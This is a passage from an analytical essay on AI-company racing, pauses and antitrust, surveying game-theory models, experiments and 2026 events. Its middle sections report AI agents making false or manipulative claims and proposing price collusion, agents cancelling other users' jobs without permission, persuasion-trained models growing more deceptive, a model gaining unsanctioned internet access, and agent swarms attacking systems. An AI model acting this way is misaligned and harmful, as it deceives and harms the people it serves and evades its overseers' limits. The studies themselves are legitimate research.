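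Better monitoring can therefore make restraint harder before it makes it easier. In this example, shortening the detection time from four years to one destroys an agreement that would have held, while shortening it to six months makes restraint possible again in a different way. A monitoring system that is only moderately fast may not help rivals who barely trust each other.

Even a one-in-twelve chance that the rival is rational can be enough for a joint stop to hold, but only because racing is so dangerous in this example. If the danger were 60% a year instead of 100%, and news took a year to arrive, each company would have to think the other at least 58% likely to be rational, compared with 12% in the original example.

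### Slowing down without stopping

Most proposals ask companies to slow down while safety research catches up, and a company that slows down can speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models this case. In the model, safety research advances at a steady speed g, measured as a share of the companies' top speed. Both companies risk a disaster only when the most advanced AI exceeds what safety research can handle. Each company can either race at top speed or keep pace with safety research.

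Suppose again that a year of progress at top speed raises a company's own profit by 50% and lowers its rival's by 25%. Safety moves at half of top speed, and the danger beyond the limit is a constant λ per year. Two companies that start level with each other and with safety then face one of three situations:

| Danger beyond the limit | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5% a year | Only racing is an equilibrium |
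| 12.5% to 25% a year | Racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria |
| Above 25% a year | Racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace is |

The lower cutoff comes from what the two could gain by racing together. At top speed, each company's profit grows by a net 25% a year, and at half speed by 12.5%. Racing therefore adds 12.5 points of growth, and below that level of danger it is worth the risk even for the two of them jointly. In general the cutoff is

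(1 − g)(α − β)

where α is the gain from a company's own progress and β is the loss from its rival's.

If the danger is above the upper cutoff, a leader prefers to slow down for a while even though its rival is still catching up. A company that slows down alone gives up half of the 50% growth from its own progress, while its rival's progress hurts it either way. The cutoff is therefore (1 − g)α, or 25% a year.

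The middle range works like a stag hunt played over time. If both companies expect a race, neither can end it by slowing down alone. If both expect restraint, they can hold back even without a regulator, because speeding up would set off a race.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier because companies lose less by keeping pace with it. If safety research moved at 80% of top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 5% and 10% a year. More patient companies can cooperate more easily when the danger keeps growing as they get further ahead of safety. But if AI is already far beyond the limit when the companies consider slowing down, they may race on because they think safety would take too long to catch up.

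Hidden progress makes the threat of a race less effective. Companies often use models internally before they release them. If a rival can see only released models, a company can race in secret and build a lead before the rival responds. With the numbers above and profits discounted at 30% a year, an agreement can hold with a response delay of up to 4.5 years if the danger is 20% a year, but only 1.2 years if the danger is 15%. If the danger is above the upper cutoff, the agreement holds however long the delay.

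The paper suggests letting outside evaluators follow a company's internal work, so that its rivals learn of a breach before they see it in a product. Faster information always helps here, unlike in the table above, apparently because evaluators would expose a company that speeds up, which deters it from doing so. In the earlier model, rivals learn that a company has *stopped*, so a distrustful rival is tempted to wait for that news before stopping itself.

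### Why might greater danger fail to deter anyone?

In the models above, enough danger usually makes restraint possible. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose an AI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deploying it costs 10. There is an 80% chance that it works and a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each side 500. The leader can then expect

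80 − 100 − 10 = −30

and the follower can expect −100. Leading is better by 70, so each side tries to be first even though the winner expects a loss.

If the disaster were ten times as bad, the leader would expect −930 and the follower −1,000, so leading would still be better by 70. The disaster hurts both sides equally, so making it worse doesn't change the advantage of leading over following. Tan calls the range of cases in which a side deploys despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". This region widens as the disaster gets worse, because an AI would have to be worth more to justify the risk, while the incentive to go first stays the same.

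The arithmetic is correct, but it compares only two outcomes, and in both of them somebody deploys the AI. Suppose both sides could also hold back and each get 0. A side that expected the other to hold back would do so too, since 0 is better than −30. These numbers describe a stag hunt, and Tan has found its bad equilibrium. He is right that a worse disaster doesn't break that equilibrium, but it makes the good one more attractive.

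Tan notes that Abraham and colleagues study countries that have yet to decide whether to race, while in his model the race is already underway and each side assumes the other will continue. Which description fits depends on whether rivals can still change each other's expectations. He also contrasts his race with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive. His AI race lacks this deterrent because holding back protects nobody.

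Tan agrees with Fudenberg and Koh that a disaster would hurt both sides, but they differ about what a company achieves by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a rational rival that sees the company stop will also stop once the danger is high enough, which removes the danger. In Tan's model, the rival deploys its AI anyway.

His result can become even more pessimistic when each side thinks it is the more careful one. If a company believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, being first reduces the expected loss from 150 to 100. The loss no longer cancels out, so a worse disaster gives the company a *stronger* reason to race. The same belief could also make a pause harder to sustain, because a company that distrusts its rival's safety work has more to fear if the rival breaks the agreement.

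In the example from Tan's model, without sharing, the two sides deploy the AI once it is worth 12.5, although deployment is worthwhile for them together only above 262. If the second side received about 48% of the AI's value, neither would deploy it until it was worth more than 262. Requiring the company that deploys first to post money in advance could have a similar effect, but the full amount would be twice what the disaster would cost one side, and nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe.

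Tan also doubts that a smaller AI accident would persuade rivals to stop, since the winner would still take everything. That follows if both sides are certain that the other will deploy. In a stag hunt, an accident could have a better chance of stopping them, because it might convince both at once that the danger is above the threshold, and each would know that the other had seen the accident.

### Should rivals know how far ahead the others are?

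Monitoring can reveal both whether a rival has kept an agreement and how capable it is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more knowledge of abilities made the race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) shows that such knowledge can also make a race safer.

A lab has little reason to skip a three-month safety test if it learns that it is two years behind, because skipping the test won't win the race. If it learns that it is only two weeks behind, skipping the test could put it ahead. The leader can reason the same way and skip its own test to stay in front. Public knowledge of the labs' progress therefore makes them more careful when the gap is large and less careful when it is small.

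Which effect is larger depends on contest sensitivity, or how much a small lead improves a team's odds of winning. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with even the smallest advantage wins for certain, so two rivals who know they are close have a strong incentive to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, so a small lead improves the odds only slightly and rivals gain less by skipping a test. As contest sensitivity falls, the calming effect starts to outweigh the other, and openness about capabilities reduces the danger on balance. Higher sensitivity also usually makes a race more dangerous in its own right.

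This is a reason for inspectors to be careful about what they publish. They can confirm that every lab is keeping to a speed limit without revealing exactly who is ahead. If two labs are nearly level and the first to finish takes the whole prize, revealing their positions could cause the race that the inspections are meant to prevent.

### What the heads of AI companies have said

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if the other big AI companies were willing to join, so that regulation and society had time to adjust. He replied, "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also said that he would prefer a slowdown and that it would be better for the world, but he thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".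 Hassabis said that a pause would need international collaboration.

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, but their answers don't establish that. In the first AI example above, both companies prefer a joint pause to a joint race at both a 5% and a 20% risk, but only the 5% case is a prisoner's dilemma. To tell the two cases apart, Chang would have had to ask what Hassabis would do if every rival had already stopped and none could see whether he had stopped too. Amodei's point about enforcement doesn't settle the question either, because he may expect that companies would be tempted to cheat, or only that they couldn't be sure of one another.

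If the two men meant what they said, they would not rather have everyone race than have everyone pause. This matters because no agreement could work between companies that all preferred the race. But an executive risks little by supporting a pause that seems unlikely to happen, and doing so makes the company look responsible. Executives also answer to investors, who may judge the risks differently.

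Employees have been similarly cautious. In July 2026, staff from several AI companies asked Washington to support tools for pacing AI development, but Fortune (2026) notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. It would be better evidence if a company made an offer that required a sacrifice, such as letting outside inspectors examine its unreleased models before its rivals agreed to do the same.

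## What do experiments and the AI market show so far?

Researchers can run experiments to see whether people show restraint when it costs them money. They can run similar tests on language models, which already buy, sell and negotiate for rival owners.

### People in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and had pairs of them play the heads of two rival technology companies. The main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players choose between safe and unsafe development at the same moment. A safe choice moves a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moves it one and a half. Players also earn a small amount each round, in units worth two pence. In each cell, the player's own earnings come first:

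| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied players face the same risk, and losers face none.

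In a race of exactly nine rounds, these rules give a player the following expected earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always race earn slightly more than two who never do, so racing is not a trap for them. At 60% or 90%, two players who always race earn much less. Yet in all three groups, a player with a careful rival gains a lot from a single unsafe choice, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. Contest sensitivity is at its maximum, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

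Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected people to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and people's taste for gambling, measured separately, to predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both risk levels. The researchers then added the 10% group, which chose it 64% of the time. Players responded only weakly to the danger. From the lowest to the highest risk, the value of always racing fell by almost 90%, while the share of unsafe choices fell by eight percentage points.

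The rival's behavior was a much stronger predictor. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. Someone with an otherwise 50% chance of choosing it would then have about a 70% chance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. In simpler analyses that average over all situations, players who were behind were no more reckless than those who were ahead. The findings about rivals and race position also came from searching the data after the registered predictions had failed, so they need a new test.

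Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased unsafe choices. Measuring that would require some participants to play alone. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the results don't show how competitors weigh harm to the public. They do give some reason to think that people copy each other's recklessness, and perhaps each other's caution.

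### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human figure of 56%, and three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time.

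Averages can hide very different ways of playing. Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high. Two players who could decide together would agree on roughly the same strategy. Opus 5 also responded much more sharply to danger than people did. But it played against a copy of itself, which tends to make the same choices, and this probably makes restraint easier. The results can't show how a careful model would fare against a reckless one.

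A model may also choose sensibly without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed an older and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and an expected payoff 17% of the time. When they replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the model's choices changed depending on which letter stood for safe.

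Wording also had a large effect on newer models. Describing the company's head as very fond of risk, rather than very averse to it, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In people, a measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to unsafe play. Adding rivals had no consistent effect on the two models that Pham and colleagues tested in larger groups. GPT-5-nano's unsafe share was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. This is only weak evidence against the theories in which more companies make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs changed with the number of players.

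### What does a model learn when it trains to win?

In these races, the models kept the habits they already had, but companies can also train a model on what succeeds in a market. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. Another language model simulated twenty people, who each read both messages, gave their thoughts and chose one.

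El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the simulated readers would think of each message. The researchers tested the trained models on products, candidates and articles that had not appeared in training.

The trained models usually won more often. With the second kind of training, Qwen won 57.5% of the social media contests against its untrained version, and Llama won 55.9% of the sales contests against its own. Some of this advantage held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

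A different language model then checked the messages for false or harmful content. With the second kind of training, the share of messages with each problem changed as follows:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
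| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The problem became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

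The paper's best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation. It comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from roughly 17 false posts to 49 across 1,024 test articles. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter. In a comment on Language Log's post *Moloch's bargain*, an editor complained about the "spurious precision" of such numbers. The complaint is fair, though a small rate can matter when a model writes millions of posts.

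Another problem is that the paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, though the two results come from different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points in sales became only 5.7% more deceptive, while the version that became 14% more deceptive gained 5.9 points.

Training barely improved Qwen's sales, yet its false claims rose by between 40% and 57%, depending on the kind of training. Some of the increase may therefore come from training on a model's own writing, whether or not that writing wins customers. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help to separate this effect from that of choosing messages that win customers.

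The simulated readers saw only the messages, not the product descriptions or articles behind them. They couldn't check whether a message was true, so a false detail could win them over with no risk of being caught. A seller with no competitors would have the same reason to train its model this way. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the danger of rewarding persuasion than about the danger of having more rivals.

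### Agents that run rival shops

Agents can also mislead each other without any such training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which several language models, usually four, each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a year. They compete for the same customers and can email one another. Their instructions are to make a profit, and neither encourage nor forbid deception.

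The researchers used a language model to classify 2,583 emails and checked factual claims against the simulator's records. They judged 12.6% of the emails to be false, manipulative, threatening or an attempt at collusion. Most of these contained false claims. In one attempt at collusion, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to Gemini 3 Pro that they coordinate prices "to keep margins healthy for everyone", which would have ended a price war at the customers' expense.

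An agent that had received such an email had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, and running low on stock raised the odds by a similar factor. More capable models were no more likely to behave badly. As in the experiment with people, bad conduct by one side went along with bad conduct by the other. But the study had no comparison group of agents that traded without competing, so it can't show how much of the dishonesty was caused by competition.

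*Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes two ways simulated markets of this kind can fail. In one, firms undercut each other until the market collapses, much like Fisher's railroads. In the other, a single seller with many false identities floods the market with fraudulent listings, as in Akerlof's account of lemons. A small model trained to keep its firm stable and to recognize fraud did better than larger ones, so models can be trained to keep a market healthy as well as to win.

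### One agent for each user, or one for everyone?

If rivalry between agents causes waste, a single agent that serves everybody might avoid it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where several users need the same limited resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an AI computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the others, patients need urgent appointments at a full clinic, programmers want their changes in the next software release, and groups order food or book a trip together.

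Separate agents did worse than the single agent in all four settings. With the shared budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. The gap was much smaller for the software release, where the single agent achieved 92% and separate agents achieved 81%.

Selfishness explains only part of this. Many agents did too little. As groups grew from 4 to 16 users, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, agents often paid before reading any message from another user's agent. At the clinic, Opus 5 often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

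Some agents harmed their rivals. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per trial, while Opus 5 never did. Trials with such interference usually had a higher total score than trials of the same scenario without it. Judged only by the sum of gains and losses, they would look better, even though the users whose jobs were canceled or cut back got nothing in return.

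Simple rules closed much of the gap. When the researchers told every clinic agent to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the single agent without these instructions. In the group orders, blocking payment until the agent had read its messages turned 73% of the previously failed Opus 5 trials into successes.

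Agents followed these rules without penalties, which suggests that most of the trouble was poor coordination rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals with more to gain from breaking a rule might not follow it. Paliskara and colleagues add that there may be nobody who can set rules when agents working for strangers interact.

### Who gains from cheaper AI?

Outside the laboratory, the clearest benefit of competition between AI companies is that users get more for their money. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, has been falling about 13-fold a year. For some tasks, the cost has fallen even faster. In January 2025, getting 75% of the answers right on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months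 later, it cost 0.04 cents.

Better chips and methods would have lowered costs even without competition, but a company without rivals could have kept more of the savings. Rivals have undercut each other, as when Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it did about as well as Anthropic's best models at coding for about half the cost per task.

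As in the price war, a lower price is good for society only if the additional use does more good than harm. Cheaper AI helps people who couldn't afford a tutor or a translator before, but it also helps people who want to write malicious software. The fall in cost covers both uses, so it doesn't measure whether society is better off.

### How long does a lead last?

The race models assume that being first brings a large reward. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, dispute this, mainly for the contest between the United States and China. They argue that AI competition, unlike the race to the moon, has no finish line. A country that gets ahead gains only a temporary advantage unless it uses that advantage to disable its rival permanently.

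They also argue that knowledge leaks to rivals. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The company revealed little about how o1 worked, but rivals now knew that the approach was worth copying, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train a model on a rival's answers. Anthropic has reported that Chinese companies did this through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company that moves faster can therefore help the rivals behind it.

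Recent rankings fit this picture. On October 28, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index, although only selected users had access to it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, then took the top spot. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

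If customers switch as easily as the rankings change, a head start is worth little, and companies have less reason to release products too early. But rankings don't show how many customers switch.

Companies may still have good reason to race even when leads are short. High-frequency traders race for tiny leads because there are so many to win. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, which is hard to explain if a month near the top is worth nothing.

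The strongest reply to Arbel and Tokson is that AI may soon speed up its own development. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic withheld the bulk of the most informative evidence from the published report because it might help other developers go faster, which suggests that the company also thinks knowledge leaks.

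Arbel and Tokson answer that such a lead would last only if each improvement made the next one easier. They expect diminishing returns and think that chips and electricity will limit progress. They also think rivals would catch up soon after their own systems could improve themselves.

That last step does not follow automatically. Suppose a follower goes through the same stages as the leader, three months later. If both double their speed at a certain stage, the follower stays three months behind, but the leader now makes as much progress in those three months as it used to make in six. A three-month gap could eventually decide a war or a market if the pace keeps doubling, or become unimportant if returns diminish or methods leak.

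The belief that there is a race can also make countries and companies speed up. Arbel and Tokson point out that when one country speeds up because it fears another, the other sees this as a threat and speeds up too. If each company thinks the first to automate research will win everything, it has a reason to hurry even if they are all wrong.

### What do OpenAI's pauses show?

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, and that it can halt a job's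 model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

These were real interruptions, and OpenAI did not wait for its competitors to join. They show that a leading company can stop alone, but not that it can stop for long. In Gan's racing example with three labs, a lab that delays alone for a month loses about 2.75% of its expected gain, so it would lose about 1% by delaying for 11 days. Even a lab in a full-speed race would accept that loss if the pause reduced the danger by slightly more.

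OpenAI's reasons are harder to establish than its actions. Its managers may have feared what the model could do next. They may also, or instead, have worried about regulators and the press, since Reuters had reported on September 4 that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in the spring. Paliskara and colleagues cite that incident and another, involving the AI company Hugging Face, as examples of serious harm from groups of agents.

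It is also unclear what OpenAI lost through the pauses. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the model ranked just behind Claude Fable 5.2. Without the pauses, the model might have ranked first, or it might have come out two weeks earlier and had the same rank by December.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Several companies have published frameworks describing the safeguards they will use as their models become more dangerous. Some of these frameworks explicitly make the safeguards depend on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not add meaningfully to the overall risk, and announce the change. It would also have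 to remain more careful than the other developer.

Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI scores 8 while a careless rival scores 3. The clause would let OpenAI move down toward 3 but not reach it. If every other company had a similar clause, one careless competitor could lower standards across the whole industry, though no company would end up below that competitor. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but the company that wants to relax its rules also decides whether the condition holds.

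A serious argument for such a clause is that holding back may protect nobody once a rival has released a dangerous system. As with a pause, this argument is much weaker if each additional system adds danger.

In February 2026, Anthropic also changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to do all of the latter alone. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the world could become less safe. Critics can reply that this argument is also convenient for a company with competitors to beat. The policy's text does not establish whether competition motivated the change.

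### Can companies compete upward on safety?

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has long argued that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". If one company adopts a good practice and gains customers, employees or a better reputation from it, the others will copy the practice. The first company then loses its advantage, but everyone is safer.

Safety frameworks are the standard example of AI companies imitating each other's safety practices. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Imitation is only one possible explanation, because the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so they now need one even if they don't care about their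 reputation. Publishing a framework is also much cheaper than delaying a profitable model because of it.

Buyers can recognize and reward some kinds of safety. A business that uses AI agents will notice if they delete files or invent figures, and may switch to a more reliable supplier. Arbel and Tokson list reliability among the things that users care about, along with cost and speed. By contrast, a customer who pays more to a careful company only slightly reduces the chance that a model's successor will escape human control, and shares that benefit with everyone on Earth, including those who bought from the cheapest supplier.

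## When is an agreement among rivals a remedy, and when is it a cartel?

In 1969, a hockey stick fractured the skull of Boston Bruins player Ted Green. Few professionals wore helmets at the time. One player told *Newsweek* that this was foolish, that he went without a helmet because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, a 1973 article by the economist Thomas Schelling, opens with this story.

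Suppose a player without a helmet sees and hears a little better, which gives him an edge worth 3 over a helmeted opponent, who loses 3. The extra risk of injury lowers his own payoff by 2. If both players wear helmets, each gets 0. If only one takes his off, he gains 1 and his opponent loses 3. If both take them off, neither has an edge and each loses 2. Each player does better without a helmet whatever the opponent does, yet both would vote for a rule requiring helmets.

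Some players may have feared ridicule more than losing an edge. If so, their situation was a stag hunt, and a helmet rule solves that too. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979, and the last player without one retired in 1997.

Rivals' support for a common rule is not enough reason to approve it, because two sellers in a price war would also welcome a rule that kept the price high.

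### The people who don't get a vote

Let R be what an agreement is worth to the rivals together and O what it is worth to outsiders. The rivals want the agreement if R is positive, but society gains from it only if R + O is positive. With helmets, R is positive and O is close to zero, since fans see much the same game. In the earlier price war, an agreement to keep the price high would have been worth 120 to the sellers and cost the buyers 220.

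The rivals' vote can also mislead when they oppose a rule that would help other people. New York garages that win customers by passing dirty cars might well vote against stricter inspections, though the people who breathe the exhaust would benefit.

So the test has to include the effect on outsiders, which somebody has to estimate. The rivals often know the most about their own product, but they also have the most to gain from an estimate that favors them. Courts and regulators have had to decide how far to trust them.

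### Engineers who would not quote a price

The National Society of Professional Engineers, an American association with some 69,000 members, had a code of ethics that barred engineers from competing on price. A customer who wanted a bridge designed had to choose an engineer by reputation and only then discuss the fee. If they couldn't agree, the customer could try another engineer. An engineer whose customer insisted on comparing prices first was supposed to withdraw.

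The US government sued under the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law. The Society answered that price competition would lead engineers to skimp on design work, making buildings and bridges dangerous.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defense that competitive bidding would endanger the public, without deciding whether the danger was real. It accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective work. But Congress had chosen competition as the general rule in the Sherman Act, and the Court thought an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that believed competition was harmful would have to get an exemption from Congress.

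The engineers' argument had some economic merit. Drivers who cross a bridge don't choose its designer, and a town council may not be able to tell a careful design from a careless one. But the engineers' remedy, a ban on comparing prices, was a poor one. It made high fees easier to charge but didn't oblige anyone to spend the money on a safer bridge, and it covered simple jobs as well as complex ones. Licensing exams, building codes and inspections deal with bad designs directly.

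When the rivals are right, the Court's approach means the public may have to wait years for a legislature to act. But it also prevents the people who would collect the higher fees from deciding how much safety those fees pay for.

### Carmakers who agreed not to clean too well

Diesel engines give off nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Many diesel cars inject a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust, which turns most of these gases into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

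From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, discussed the use of AdBlue to clean exhaust at regular technical meetings. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks, how far a car should go between refills and how much AdBlue it would use on average. Each could then be confident that the others would not try to win customers with cleaner exhaust than the law required.

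In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed around €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. It was the first time the Commission had treated an agreement on technical development, without any price-fixing or division of markets, as a cartel. The offense was agreeing not to do better than the emissions limits required, so the decision did not depend on whether the cars broke those limits.

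For the carmakers, R was positive because they avoided a costly contest over cleaning exhaust. O was negative for anyone who breathed the exhaust, and for buyers who might have preferred a cleaner car or a bigger tank. As in the earlier safety example, competition hurt the carmakers but benefited everyone else, and the agreement let the carmakers avoid it.

The Commission told the companies that some of their cooperation was acceptable, such as standardizing the filler neck for AdBlue and discussing quality standards for the fluid. A common filler neck helps drivers refill and doesn't stop any carmaker from cleaning its exhaust more thoroughly.

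Lawmakers had set a minimum standard for emissions, and the companies had privately agreed not to do better. It is therefore useful to ask whether a safety agreement lets its members do more than it requires. Outsiders will also find it hard to judge an agreement they don't know about. This one ran for five years, and the case against it relied heavily on a member's confession.

### Agreements that leave someone out

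Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, generalizes the problem in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020). He points out that members of a group can also cooperate to harm everyone outside it, although people often blame society's troubles on failures to cooperate.

Suppose three firms earn 30 each. Two of them agree to buy up a part that all three need, after which they earn 40 each and the third earns 5. The pair gains 20, the third firm loses 25, and the total falls from 90 to 85. If all three had bargained together, the third would have refused this deal. An agreement among everyone it affects leaves no outsiders to harm, but an agreement among only some of them can harm the rest, so going from no cooperation to a little may do harm even where full cooperation would do good.

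Buterin is mainly concerned with blockchains, where a majority of the people who validate transactions could conspire to block or reverse other people's payments. But he also wants honest users to be able to organize, so they can abandon a captured system and continue without the attackers. He therefore looks for designs that make it easy for a broad group to cooperate but hard for a small group to collude. Collusion is difficult partly because any member may betray the rest, as Daimler did.

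Partial agreements don't always hurt those left out. If two factories agreed to install filters, their neighbors would benefit. Buterin's argument is a reason to check who is left out of an agreement and how it would affect them.

### The call to pace AI development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that AI companies increase their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the incident involving Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

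His plan does not stop training, and it has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

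A company that invites inspectors in restricts nobody else. The cartel question arises at the second step, a joint limit on progress, because it restricts how fast every member can improve what it sells. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Employees had already made a related appeal in July. Their letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. It said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Stan (2026) reported on the early signatures in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the list later grew to 1,171. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination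 may be necessary. In a stag hunt, such common knowledge could be valuable even before any rule exists.

Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription.

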